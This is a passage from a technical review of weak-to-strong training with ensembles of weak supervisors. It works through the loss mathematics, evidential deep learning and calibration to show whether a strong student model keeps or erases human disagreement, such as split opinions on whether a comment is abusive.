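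That last difference may matter most. On three image tasks with unfamiliar data, the Bayesian method averaged 47.8% accuracy with supervisors that differed only by seed, below the plain ensemble's 49.7%. It led 44.2% to 43.4% when Jeon and colleagues used three different architectures as supervisors, and 50.1% to 49.4% when they trained each supervisor on a different part of the data. These leads are small, but they fit the idea that the Bayesian method needs supervisors that differ in more than their seed, as the five on SciQ did. If so, researchers can't assume that it will work with whatever set of models is easiest to produce.

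### What other methods do with disagreement

RAVEN has the student learn how much weight to give each supervisor. Training starts with equal weights, on items where all the supervisors give the same answer. It then uses the full dataset and alternates between updating the student and updating the weights. In most cases the most accurate supervisor ended up with the largest weight, even though the student never saw true labels. On the product reviews, with a Llama student and unfamiliar reviewers, RAVEN reached 71.1%, compared with 68.5% for the plain average.

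This is impressive for finding correct answers, but it could seriously distort how opinion is represented. The three supervisors from the earlier example gave probabilities for "abusive" of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.51, which average 0.62. If their weights drift to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the student's target rises to about 0.75 and mostly reflects the first supervisor. Jeon and colleagues introduce their supervisors as representing annotators with diverse backgrounds, but they admit that random seeds alone may not capture the diversity of human annotators.

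*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), with a similar aim, replaces one generalist supervisor with several specialists and tries to identify the most suitable one. This is reasonable where expertise explains the disagreement, since a radiologist's opinion on an X-ray should count for more than a dermatologist's. But the method doesn't address comments that two equally competent readers judge differently.

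Instead of choosing among supervisors, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *EnsemW2S*, merge them. They adapt AdaBoost, a classic method that trains models one after another and has each new model concentrate on what the earlier ones got wrong. Here the method works on tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time:

1. Train a weak model on labeled examples, and find the tokens it gets wrong.
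2. Train the next weak model on a sample that favors those tokens, and repeat for up to five models.
3. To label a new question, average the models' probabilities for each next token, giving more weight to models with lower error, and draw a token from the result.
4. Train the student on the finished answer.

The supervisors in EnsemW2S are designed to differ, but only in which errors they are meant to fix. Drawing tokens at random could occasionally let a minority answer through, but the student still gets only one answer per question. On multiple-choice questions, Agrawal and colleagues can replace the generated text with the closest option, which leaves no record of how the supervisors divided.

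They tested it on science and mathematics questions with known answers, with Qwen2.5-3B models as supervisors and Qwen2.5-7B as the student. On Quartz, a set of questions about how one quantity affects another, the student's accuracy rose from 85.0% with a single supervisor to 88.1% with the group, close to the 88.8% that a student trained on true labels reached. When the supervisors had seen only easy questions and the test questions were hard, the gain was smaller, from 83.3% to 85.7%.

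Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, treat disagreement as a warning that a label may be wrong. Their student scores individual steps in a chain of reasoning about biology, such as whether switching off one gene changes the activity of another. They use "weak" more loosely, to mean that no expert has checked the labels, and one of the labelers is larger than the student (32 billion parameters compared with 4 billion).

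That large model judges each step three times, under different prompts. Three smaller models try to complete the reasoning from that point, and each votes "correct" if at least half of its attempts reach the right final answer. The majority of these six votes becomes the label. Chan and colleagues then compute the agreement among the labelers, which is 1 when they are unanimous and 0.75 when they split three to three, and the average agreement on the 20 most similar steps. They use these two scores to choose examples and to exclude some labels from the training loss.

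Training only on labels with high agreement on both scores worked nearly as well as training on all the labels. The student reached an F1 of about 64% on a type of cell it had not seen, using about 62% of the step labels. This supports the view that disagreement often marks bad labels when a question has a factual answer. However, results on the new cell type improved when the training data also included steps where the labelers disagreed but were mostly unanimous on similar steps. Even steps with low agreement on both scores sometimes helped, and Chan and colleagues suggest that a few of these were hard questions with correct labels.

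Their theory also assumes what they call calibration, but they mean that a label's reliability score equals the chance that the label is correct. For the comment "You people never learn", no such chance exists if both readings are legitimate. Such a filter would tend to drop that comment from training, along with the other items people disagree on most.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) applies the same principle to a single supervisor. It queries the supervisor several times, then filters out uncertain labels or gives them less weight. It lists as a limitation that these techniques may not fully address the subjectivity and variability of human labels.

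### Did any of them measure fit to human opinion?

None of the three larger studies measured calibration to human disagreement in its main experiments. Agrawal and colleagues report accuracy and PGR, and Chan and colleagues mainly report F1, on questions with known answers. Jeon and colleagues came closest to matters of opinion, because one of their tasks trained models on which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The three supervisors replaced the human feedback in training, and GPT-4o judged the finished student's answers. With familiar data, the win rate was 63.6% for RAVEN, 62.8% for the Bayesian method and 61.4% for the plain ensemble. These win rates measure how often GPT-4o favored the student's answers, not whether the student could predict which pairs of answers would divide people.

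Outside weak-to-strong training, researchers have compared groups of models with people directly. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) tests whether a weighted mixture of nine language models' answers to Pew Research survey questions can match an individual respondent's answers. It uses held-out data to compare the best single model, a plain average and two kinds of fitted weights. Unlike the weak-to-strong studies, it has human and model answers to the same questions. But it fits the mixture to one person at a time instead of to the spread of opinion, and it does not train a student model on the result.

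## What does the training loss pass on from a group of supervisors?

The training formulas are enough to answer part of the question, even without a comparison with human votes. Training adjusts a student to make one number, the loss, as small as possible, so information about the supervisors that doesn't affect the loss can't reach the student. In both the naive method and the Bayesian method of Cui and colleagues, the loss depends on the supervisors only through their average prediction. The Bayesian method can also pull the student's probabilities away from that average.

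### Adding the losses averages the supervisors

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy. If the target gives answer k a probability of q_k and the student gives it p_k, then

cross-entropy(q, p) = −(sum over answers of q_k × log p_k)

The cross-entropy loss equals the KL divergence between the target and the student's prediction plus the entropy of the target. Training the student doesn't change the target's entropy, so the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the target.

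The naive method computes this loss against each supervisor and adds up the results. Write q_ik for the probability that supervisor i gives to answer k, and w_i for that supervisor's weight. Since log p_k is the same whichever supervisor the student is compared with, the sums can swap places:

sum over i of w_i × cross-entropy(q_i, p) = −(sum over k of (sum over i of w_i × q_ik) × log p_k)

If the weights add up to one, the inner sum is the supervisors' weighted mean probability for answer k. The total loss is therefore the cross-entropy to the ensemble mean. (If the weights add up to some other number, the whole loss is multiplied by that number, and the best prediction stays where it was.)

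Suppose three supervisors give a comment a 100% chance of being abusive and two give it 0%. If the student gives it 70%, its loss is −log 0.7, or 0.36, against each of the three and −log 0.3, or 1.20, against each of the two, for an average of 0.70. If all five supervisors give it 60% instead, the student's loss against each is 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 1.20, which is also 0.70. The two groups produce the same average loss for any prediction the student could make, so a 3–2 split trains the student in the same way as five supervisors that all give 60%.

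The naive ensemble is therefore ordinary soft-label training, with the ensemble mean as the soft label. Averaging is mostly good for calibration to human disagreement, because it keeps the 40% who said no. If the ensemble mean matches the human label distribution, so does the student's best prediction, even though the training doesn't show which supervisor gave which label.

Unequal weights, like those Cui and colleagues used on SLURP, can make the target differ from the share of supervisors who chose an answer. If two of five supervisors had a weight of 0.3 each and only those two called the comment abusive, the target for "abusive" would be 60%, even though 40% of the supervisors chose that answer.

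The average doesn't show whether the supervisors disagree with each other or are each unsure. A student that could report this might be more useful, for example to a moderator who wants to know whether "60% abusive" means that opinion is split or that the supervisors didn't understand the comment. The Bayesian method seems designed to do this, because its student predicts more than one set of probabilities.

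### The Dirichlet distribution and evidential deep learning

A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. It has one positive parameter per answer, α_1 to α_K, and its density at the probabilities π_1 to π_K is proportional to the product of π_k^(α_k − 1) over all K answers. The parameters sum to α_0, the Dirichlet strength, and the mean probability of answer k is α_k / α_0.

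With two answers, the parameters (3, 2) and (30, 20) both have a mean of 60%, but they differ in how far the true share might lie from it. The standard deviation is 20 percentage points for (3, 2) and about 7 for (30, 20). The parameters (1, 1) make every share equally likely. If someone starts from (1, 1) and adds one to the matching parameter for each vote, two votes for "abusive" and one against give (3, 2), while 29 for and 19 against give (30, 20). The strength then reflects how many votes the estimate is based on.

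Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, trained neural networks to produce such parameters directly. An ordinary classifier always outputs one set of probabilities, even for an input unlike anything in its training data. When Sensoy et al. rotated an image of the digit 1, an ordinary network classified it as a 2 or a 5 with high probability. They wanted a network whose output could show that it had no evidence for any class.

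In their method, which they called evidential deep learning, the network outputs a nonnegative amount of "evidence" for each class. Adding one to each amount gives the Dirichlet parameters, so no parameter falls below 1. The uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the sum of the parameters, called the Dirichlet strength. For example, with ten classes and 40 units of evidence for one of them, the parameters are 41 and nine 1s, the strength is 50, and the uncertainty is 10/50, or 0.2. With no evidence for any class, the uncertainty is 1.

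Sensoy and colleagues considered several losses. Cui and colleagues use the simplest one, which treats a supervisor's label as a single draw: the Dirichlet distribution produces a set of probabilities, and those probabilities produce the label. To find how likely label k is, one averages its probability over all the sets that the Dirichlet distribution could produce. That average is just the mean, α_k / α_0, so the loss is

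−log(α_k / α_0) = log α_0 − log α_k

This part of the loss is the cross-entropy between the label and the predicted mean. Multiplying every parameter by ten increases both logarithms by the same amount, so the loss doesn't change. For example, a vote for "abusive" adds log(5/3), or 0.51, to the loss when the parameters are (3, 2), and log(50/30), which is the same, when they are (30, 20). Votes can therefore train the student to predict the right mean, but for a given mean, this part of the loss is the same at every strength.

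In this method, the regularizer sets the strength instead. It is an added penalty on evidence for answers that the label didn't name. For each label, the method replaces the named answer's parameter with 1 and computes the KL divergence from the resulting Dirichlet distribution to the flat one, in which every parameter is 1. With two answers and parameters (a, b), a vote for the first answer adds a penalty of log b + 1/b − 1, which is zero when b is 1 and grows as b increases. A vote for the second answer adds the same penalty on a.

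Sensoy and colleagues designed this penalty for data with one correct label per item. They describe the evidence it removes as "misleading", which makes sense for digits. But when supervisors disagree about whether a comment is abusive, each vote penalizes the evidence for the opposite label, so the method penalizes the evidence for both opinions.

Cui and colleagues compute the likelihood term and the penalty for each possible label, multiply them by the probability that a supervisor gives to that label, and add up the results over supervisors with fixed weights. The sums can swap places here just as they did in the naive method, so the complete Bayesian loss also depends only on the ensemble mean. Three supervisors certain of yes and two certain of no still produce the same training as five who say 60%. The student predicts a whole Dirichlet distribution, but the training gives it no information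 about how far its supervisors differ. (The optional auxiliary confidence loss adds the student's own top answer to the average and doesn't bring this information back.)

### How a 4-to-1 vote becomes 69%

The regularizer also affects the mean. Cui and colleagues don't work out by how much, but their formulas determine it. Suppose four of five equally weighted supervisors say yes and one says no, and write λ for the weight on the regularizer. The loss for parameters (a, b) is

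log(a + b) − 0.8 log a − 0.2 log b + λ × [0.8 × (log b + 1/b − 1) + 0.2 × (log a + 1/a − 1)]

If neither parameter can be below 1, the best value of b is exactly 1. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero then gives

(1 + λ)a² − 4a − λ = 0, so a = (2 + √(4 + λ + λ²)) / (1 + λ)

With a regularizer weight of 1, a is about 2.22, so the best prediction is (2.22, 1), whose mean is 2.22/3.22, or 69%. The loss there is 0.581, compared with 0.628 at (4, 1), which would match the votes. A student that minimizes this loss perfectly predicts a 69% majority when the actual majority is 80%. As the weight approaches zero, a approaches 4 and the mean approaches 80%.

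The same calculation for other splits gives the following:

| Supervisors' average for the leading answer | Learned mean, weight 1 | Strength, weight 1 | Learned mean, weight 0.1 | Strength, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 2.2 | 59% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 69% | 3.2 | 79% | 4.7 |
| 90% | 82% | 5.6 | 89% | 9.2 |

The number of supervisors doesn't affect any of these values, because the loss uses only the average of their votes. Four votes out of five and 400 out of 500 both lead to (2.22, 1). Counting votes from a flat prior would give (5, 2) for the small group and (401, 101) for the large one, with means of 71% and 79.9%. Vote counting therefore also pulls small samples toward an even split, but its pull fades as votes accumulate, while the pull in the evidential loss stays the same however many supervisors vote.

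The strength doesn't measure the amount of evidence either. A 60/40 split among a thousand supervisors gives a strength of 2.2, barely above the value of 2 that is supposed to mean "no evidence". But if only three supervisors vote and all of them say yes, the loss keeps falling as the strength grows without limit. The smaller parameter is always 1 at the best prediction, so the strength is exactly 1 / (1 − mean). For a two-way choice, the Dirichlet distribution therefore adds no information beyond the predicted mean.

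This distortion is easy to undo because it moves every item with the same split by the same amount. For the same reason, it worsens the reliability term of the Brier score but leaves the resolution term unchanged. With a weight of 1, the original odds equal 2a − 1/a, which for the 4-to-1 vote is 4.45 − 0.45, or 4. Uniform softening can improve an overconfident student's score by itself, so researchers who compare a Bayesian student with a naive one should first soften the naive student's predictions to the same degree.

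How much of this happened in Cui and colleagues' experiments depends on two details. One is whether they kept the minimum of 1 for each parameter. They say only that the student predicts α, but the minimum is standard. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), for example, computes the evidence with a function that is always positive and then adds one. This detail matters little, because without the minimum the best parameters for the 4-to-1 vote are about (2.05, 0.89), and the mean is still 70%.

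The regularizer's weight matters much more. Sensoy and colleagues raised it by 0.1 per pass through the training data until it reached 1. Cui and colleagues made only two passes in their classification experiments, so on that schedule the weight would have stopped at 0.2 or lower, and an 80% majority would become 77%. But they describe the weight as rising with each training step and don't list its final value among their training settings. For text generation, they found the penalty too large compared with the likelihood term and rescaled it. The distortion in their classification students could therefore range from negligible to about ten percentage points.

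The calculation also assumes that the student can fit each item separately. A real student uses the same weights for thousands of items, and its pretraining affects which answers are easy for it to learn. The figures therefore describe the predictions that the loss pushes the student toward, and its actual predictions may get only partway there or differ in other ways.

### Losses that do use the spread

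The loss ignores disagreement between supervisors because it scores each vote on its own, as if every vote came with a freshly drawn set of probabilities. A joint likelihood assumes instead that the Dirichlet distribution produces one set of probabilities for the item, and that all the votes on that item come from this one set. Statisticians call the result the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution. With n votes in total and n_k for answer k, the probability of the votes in a given order is

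[Γ(α_0) / Γ(α_0 + n)] × product over answers of [Γ(α_k + n_k) / Γ(α_k)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. In practice, one can go through the votes in order and add one to the matching parameter after each. Under (3, 2), two votes for yes have a probability of 3/5 × 4/6, or 0.40. Under (30, 20), it is 30/50 × 31/51, or 0.36. The strength now matters, because it determines how often two votes on the same item agree: 60% of the time for (3, 2) and 53% for (30, 20).

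However, the strength can't be estimated from the votes on a single item. For four yes votes and one no vote in a given order, the joint probability is 0.056 under (4, 1) and 0.078 under (40, 10), and it approaches 0.082 as the strength goes to infinity. No finite strength can give a higher probability, because averaging over many possible shares never gives a higher probability than using the best single share, which is 80% yes. A student that fitted each item separately would always report complete certainty about the share.

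The strength can be measured only across items that the student treats as similar. For example, a student might be unable to tell apart a hundred comments with five votes each. If every comment splits 4–1 for yes, the share of yes votes seems to be the same for all of them, and the best strength is high. If 80 comments get a unanimous yes and 20 a unanimous no, the shares vary widely and the best strength is low. The average is 80% yes in both cases. Here the strength would measure how much opinion varies between items that look alike to the student. A better student that could tell the comments apart would give each one a higher strength.

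The need for pooling is general. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that estimating a Dirichlet distribution would normally require a sample of probability vectors drawn from it. A single item can't provide one, because it has only one true set of label probabilities. With one label per item, we can't estimate even those probabilities without assuming that similar items have similar labels.

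A group of weak supervisors does supply several probability vectors per item, though these are the supervisors' guesses and not draws from the truth. A student can learn to predict a Dirichlet distribution that makes those vectors likely, which is called ensemble distribution distillation. Suppose three supervisors give "abusive" 90% and two give it 15%. Their mean is 60%, and the Dirichlet distribution with the same mean and variance has a strength of about 0.8. If the five supervisors instead give it 56%, 58%, 60%, 62% and 64%, the mean is still 60% but the strength is about 300. Ensemble distribution distillation distinguishes these two groups, which the naive and Bayesian losses can't do.

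The distribution for the divided group has most of its density near 0% and 100%, which requires parameters below 1. A student that computes its parameters as evidence plus one can't represent this shape, so switching to distribution distillation would also mean dropping that rule.

*Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) combines the two goals by training a student on both the mean of its teacher's distribution and the distribution itself. For calibration to human disagreement, the mean still has to match the vote shares. Passing on the spread could help a moderator find comments the supervisors disagree on, but it wouldn't correct an ensemble whose average is wrong.

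### The dispute over evidential uncertainty

Researchers usually want a Dirichlet strength to express epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in labels that remains however much data there is. If 60% of people would call a comment abusive, the 60/40 split is aleatoric, and not knowing that the figure is 60% is epistemic. Several papers argue that evidential deep learning measures neither kind of uncertainty correctly.

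Bengs and colleagues looked at losses that average an ordinary loss over the probabilities in the predicted distribution. Sensoy and colleagues preferred a loss of this kind, based on squared error, because they found that the loss Cui and colleagues later used gave "excessively high belief masses" and was less stable. For squared error and cross-entropy, predicting the mean always costs no more than averaging over a spread of guesses. Without a regularizer, the student therefore does best by claiming complete certainty, however little data it has. (The loss of Cui and colleagues is indifferent to strength instead of favoring certainty, since it already scores the mean.)

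Adding a regularizer replaces this problem with another, because the result then depends on an arbitrary weight that the researcher picks. Bengs and colleagues simulated ten tosses of a fair coin and measured the entropy of the best-fitting distribution on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to about 10 (complete ignorance). For the same ten tosses, the entropy was 0 with a regularizer weight of 0.00001 and 9.6 with a weight of 1.

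They also noticed that a fair coin gives the student little reason to commit. Any prediction about one toss does about equally badly, so a flat distribution can mean that the prediction hardly matters, even when the student has learned that the probability is one half. The same is true of contested comments, which fits the low strength of 2.2 for the 60/40 split in the table. If a thousand supervisors had voted on such a comment, it would be wrong to read that value as a sign that the model has little information about it.

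Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an exact form for what several evidential losses teach. They also reported an error in the proofs of Bengs and colleagues, which had set the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point to zero instead of minus infinity, but they agreed with the general criticism. Their theorem says that with a flat starting distribution and unlimited data, the best parameters are

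α_k = 1 + (1/λ) × (true probability of answer k)

The student's output is what it would be after exactly 1/λ votes on every item. For a true share of 80%, λ = 1 gives (1.8, 1.2) and a mean of 60%, λ = 0.1 gives (9, 3) and 75%, and λ = 0.01 gives (81, 21) and 79%. The theorem doesn't cover the exact loss of Cui and colleagues, which has a different likelihood term and removes the named answer from the penalty, but the 4-to-1 calculation shows the same pattern. In both cases the strength depends on the regularizer, not on the amount of data.

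Their experimental results match the theorem. As they added training data, accuracy on test images improved while the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The reported aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, even though the images and their labels stayed the same. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) by comparing the learned uncertainty with a reference distribution.

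Defenders of the method have mostly answered by revising its foundations. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) reexamines which parts of the original method are required by subjective logic, the theory behind it. Subjective logic extends ordinary probability so that a model can represent a lack of knowledge. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, place the method and its variants in a generalized Bayesian framework, with a prior, a rule for updating it and a training objective. Such a framework can justify a weight on the regularizer, but someone still has to choose the weight. Bengs and colleagues had already discussed a framework of this kind when they raised the problem.

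The better defense of evidential networks is practical, since they often do well at detecting inputs unlike their training data, which is what Sensoy and colleagues built them for. Shen and colleagues accept this but attribute it to the loss, which pushes the strength up on familiar inputs and leaves it lower on unfamiliar ones. On their account, the strength indicates how familiar an input is but doesn't measure what the network knows. In their tests, smaller values of λ always improved detection. Networks trained to imitate the spread of a real ensemble did better still, especially on the harder of two image datasets, though training the ensemble takes extra computation.

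A small λ is also the right choice for matching human opinion, since it keeps the learned mean close to the supervisors' average. The criticism of the strength therefore doesn't rule out using an evidential student's mean to estimate how people would vote, but it removes the main reason to prefer such a student over a naive one trained on the same average.

Some researchers who build on evidential deep learning accept part of the criticism. The supplement to *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026), which presents a way to convert trained classifiers into evidential ones, describes the benefits as "largely empirical rather than theoretical". It reports that multiplying a classifier's raw scores by a single number is often enough to make them usable as Dirichlet parameters, and suggests that this may reflect limitations in how evidential training works.

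## Does the strong model keep human disagreement or correct it away?

Suppose 100 people answer two questions. Sixty say that summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun, and 60 say that it is rude to open an email with "As I already explained". The 60 are wrong about summer, since the Earth is farthest from the Sun in July, during the northern summer. Weak-to-strong training is meant to produce a strong model that overrules such mistakes. But nobody is mistaken about the email, so a model that gives "rude" a probability of 99% fails to reflect the 40 people who disagreed.

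Supervisors that imitated these people perfectly would give the student the same target, 60%, for both questions, so the target can't show which answer needs correcting. One useful test is whether people would change their answers if they knew more. Someone who sees a diagram of the Earth's orbit will usually give up the mistaken belief, but someone who finds the email rude has no such fact to learn. Many real questions involve both kinds of disagreement. People might split over whether some medical advice is dangerous partly because some of them don't know that two medicines interact, and partly because some accept more risk than others. Ideally the student would correct the errors that come from not knowing about the interaction and keep the disagreement about risk.

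Burns and colleagues deliberately left differences in values aside. One stated assumption of their alignment plan is that nobody has to settle how to combine people's values before aligning a superhuman research model well enough to avoid a catastrophe. Leaving these differences aside is reasonable when the question is whether code has a security hole. However, four of their 22 language benchmarks come from an ethics dataset, with tasks such as judging whether someone's excuse is valid, and they scored those against one correct answer too.

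### How far calibration can move

A student can only correct its supervisor by making different predictions, and the size of that difference limits how much its calibration can change. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a formula for this limit. Write d for the KL divergence between the supervisor's predictions and the student's, averaged over items. Their theorem is

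|student's calibration error − supervisor's calibration error| ≤ 2 × √(1 − exp(−d))

They use the marginal calibration error, which works like per-class distributional ECE but groups items that get exactly the same probability. It also adds up the gaps over answers, so it ranges from 0 to 2. On yes/no questions it is twice the ECE.

The limit is loose. If a supervisor gives an answer 80% and the student gives it 74%, the divergence d is about 0.01, and the formula allows the calibration error to change by up to 0.20. If the student gives it 59%, d is about 0.1 and the allowed change is 0.62, so a supervisor with an error of 0.3 could have a student with an error anywhere from 0 to 0.92. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives a tighter limit of √(2d), which is 0.14 for the smaller divergence and 0.45 for the larger one.

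The theorem can apply to human disagreement because its proof uses the probability of each label given the item and doesn't require the item to have a single true label. If the label is the answer of a randomly drawn person, that probability is the share of people who give that answer.

But the proof has a gap. It starts from the definition above, which groups items by the model's prediction, and then replaces the average for each group with the true probability for each item, which can be very different. Suppose 90% of people say yes to one item and 10% to another, and a supervisor predicts 50% for both. Its marginal calibration error is zero, because half of all the answers are yes. If a student predicts almost the same, 51% and 49% respectively, the formula allows a change of only 0.03. But each item now has its own prediction, which is 39 points from the human share, so the marginal calibration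 error rises to 0.78.

The proof does establish a limit on the average item-by-item distance between the model's probabilities and the human shares. This distance is twice the one Baan and colleagues used. In the example, it falls only from 0.80 to 0.78. It is the more useful measure of calibration to human disagreement because a 50% prediction on a 90/10 item counts as an error.

The corrected result also applies to a group of supervisors, with the ensemble mean as the supervisor's prediction. If the ensemble mean is off by 25 percentage points on average on yes/no questions, a student can match people only if d is at least 0.125. A student that fits its weak labels very closely will therefore match people well only if its supervisors do. The formula doesn't show which way a student will move, so a large d could mean that the student has corrected the supervisors or that it has moved even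 further from people.

The average divergence, d, can also be small when the student differs greatly from the supervisors on the items that matter most. Suppose one comment in 20 is contested, the supervisors' mean on each contested comment is 60/40, and the student copies the supervisors exactly on the other 19. The student could move every contested comment to 86/14, and d would still be only about 0.01.

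### Imitation improved calibration and reduced accuracy

Yao and colleagues tested their ideas on CAI-Harmless, a dataset of prompts that each have two possible answers, one marked as more harmless. They used four sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained the supervisors on 4,000 pairs, had them label another 4,000 for the students, and tested on 4,000 more.

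Students of larger supervisors were more accurate. As supervisor size increased, the students' expected calibration error (ECE) fell and then rose. Yao and colleagues suggest that this reflects a trade-off between how well calibrated the supervisor is and how far the student departs from it. Their explanation is plausible, since larger models tended to be worse calibrated in their tests, but the bound in their theorem is so loose that many other curves would also fit it.

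Their test of longer training is more informative. They had the smallest model in each family supervise the larger ones and increased the number of passes through the training data, so that the students imitated their supervisor more closely. The students' accuracy and ECE both fell toward the supervisor's values, which were 92.45% and 0.049 for the smallest Pythia and 90.95% and 0.042 for the smallest GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 student became less accurate than its supervisor. Closer imitation therefore improved calibration but reduced accuracy, at least with supervisors that were better calibrated than their students.

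This is still calibration to a single label per pair, as with a majority vote. Even the smallest Pythia model predicted that label more than 92% of the time, so very few pairs can be close to an even split. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened to an item on which people split 60/40.

### Random slips and learnable patterns

Burns and colleagues' tests of different kinds of error give a better idea of what a student would do with disagreement. Besides flipping labels in their main set-up, they ran a simpler experiment in which they could control exactly what the student was able to copy. They took the internal features that a GPT-4-family model computes for SciQ science questions, and trained linear classifiers on them. The supervisors could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor perfectly. They compared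 three sources of labels:

- **A supervisor's own labels.** The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so it had copied many of the errors.
- **True labels with random flips.** With the same number of errors as before, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- **A supervisor's labels with random flips added.** The student recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

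If disagreement behaves the same way, the student would ignore people's lapses in attention and learn any disagreement that follows a pattern, which would be close to ideal. For example, if sarcastic comments divide the supervisors and plain insults don't, a student that recognizes sarcasm can learn to predict 60% for sarcastic comments and 95% for insults.

Systematic errors also follow patterns, which is a problem for this hopeful reading. When Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest questions, students learned the flips even faster than a real supervisor's errors. If the people labeling a student's training data all share a misconception about long questions, or about summer, nothing in the labels distinguishes that misconception from a shared view about rudeness.

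The other problem is that these results measure accuracy, and a student can remove an error from its top answer but keep it in its probabilities. Suppose someone flips 30% of the labels on yes/no questions at random. The student can't predict which labels are wrong, so its loss is lowest when it gives the right answer a probability of 70% on every item. Its accuracy is then perfect, but its probabilities still contain all of the random error. Random slips would therefore make the student less confident on every item, whether or not people disagree on it.

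### Will larger students copy more or less?

Burns and colleagues expected larger students to be better at copying their supervisors, but larger students agreed less often with the supervisors' mistakes. The trend was the same when they compared the models' probabilities instead of their top answers. They suggest that large pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of small ones when fine-tuning data is limited. If students have the same difficulty with minority opinions, the strongest students would preserve the least disagreement.

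But people's opinions may be much easier for a large model to copy than a small model's mistakes, because its pretraining data is full of people's opinions. Burns and colleagues raise this as a weakness of their own set-up. To test what happens when copying is very easy, they included the supervisor's answer in every question, with wording such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?". The student's average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002. If human opinion is almost as easy to copy, a future student might preserve human disagreement very well but also copy every common human mistake.

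Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out exactly what a student inherits in a simple case. Their student is linear, learns with squared loss, and can represent some patterns but not others. It inherits every error that follows a pattern it can represent, and filters out the rest. It also loses the part of the true answer that it can't represent. If A is the size of that lost part, then

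improvement over the supervisors = error filtered out − A

Under this formula, correcting errors can conflict with keeping disagreement when human vote shares are the true answer. If the student can't represent sarcasm, it loses the supervisors' mistakes about sarcastic comments, but it also loses any real disagreement about those comments. If the supervisors already match the vote shares perfectly, the student has no errors to filter out and is worse than its supervisors by A.

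Because of this filtering, two groups of supervisors with the same accuracy can also produce very different students. In one of Li and Cai's examples, both groups have an average squared error of 5, but one group's student has an error of 3 and the other's has an error of 6. The student's error depends on whether the supervisors' largest errors follow a pattern that the student can represent.

The supervisors' disagreement can't be used to detect an error they all share, because that error doesn't change the differences between them. If five supervisors all put "abusive" 20 points too low, they disagree with each other just as they would if they were right on average. Li and Cai construct two cases that have the same supervisor predictions but different true answers. The best weights for the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other, so no method can find the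 best weights from the predictions alone.

However, a few hundred human votes can help a lot. Li and Cai's theory allows noisy labels as long as they are right on average, and a random person's yes or no meets this condition when the goal is to estimate the share who say yes. Choosing weights for five supervisors requires estimating at most four unknown quantities, and the expected extra squared error is at most 4/n with n votes. With 400 votes on 400 different items, that is at most 0.01. This assumes a linear student whose predictions are known exactly, and Li and Cai ran only synthetic experiments, so a fine-tuned language model could need more votes.

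### How the confidence loss turns 62% into 81%

The auxiliary confidence loss is designed to make the student correct its supervisors, and it changes the probabilities even when the supervisors are right. Burns and colleagues combine two cross-entropy losses, one against the supervisor's probabilities and one against the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1. As with the naive ensemble, this is the same as training on a weighted average:

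target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's rounded answer

The weight α starts at 0 and rises during the first fifth of training. It ends at 0.5 for most students and 0.75 for the largest ones. If 62% of people would call a comment abusive, the supervisors match them, and the student's own answer is also "abusive", then with a weight of 0.5 the target is 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 1, or 81%. The following table shows this and some other cases:

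| Supervisors' mean for "abusive" | Student's own answer | Target, weight 0.5 | Target, weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | abusive | 81% | 90.5% |
| 62% | not abusive | 31% | 15.5% |
| 51% | abusive | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| 100% | not abusive | 50% | 25% |

With a weight of 0.75, the target favors the student's answer even when the supervisors are certain that it is wrong. If the student settles on an answer early, the target keeps reinforcing it. This is very useful if the student knows more than its supervisors. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Cui and colleagues' best results also depended on a loss of this kind.

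For contested comments, though, the extra loss distorts the targets. If the student and the supervisors favor the same answer, a weight of 0.5 leaves no target between 25% and 75%, so the student can't learn to predict a 60/40 split. The distortion is largest for the biggest students, which have the highest weight and also the largest accuracy gains. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were "typically well-calibrated", so on such data the extra loss would replace calibrated targets with overconfident ones.

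This distortion, like the one from the Bayesian method's regularizer, is easy to undo. When the student answers "abusive", a weight of 0.5 turns a share of s into 0.5 + s/2. Anyone who knew the weight could therefore recover the original shares from a student that fitted its targets perfectly. Researchers should correct for this before they conclude that a student has lost the disagreement.

The threshold for rounding the student's answer also matters. Burns and colleagues set it so that half of each batch counts as "yes", rather than fixing it at 50%. This suits their benchmarks because they had balanced the classes. On a website where few comments are abusive, a comment that only 30% of people would call abusive could easily be in the top half. The student's answer would then round to 1, making the target 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 1, or 65%, which reverses the majority. Burns and colleagues note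 that unbalanced data needs a different threshold, computed from the supervisor's predictions.

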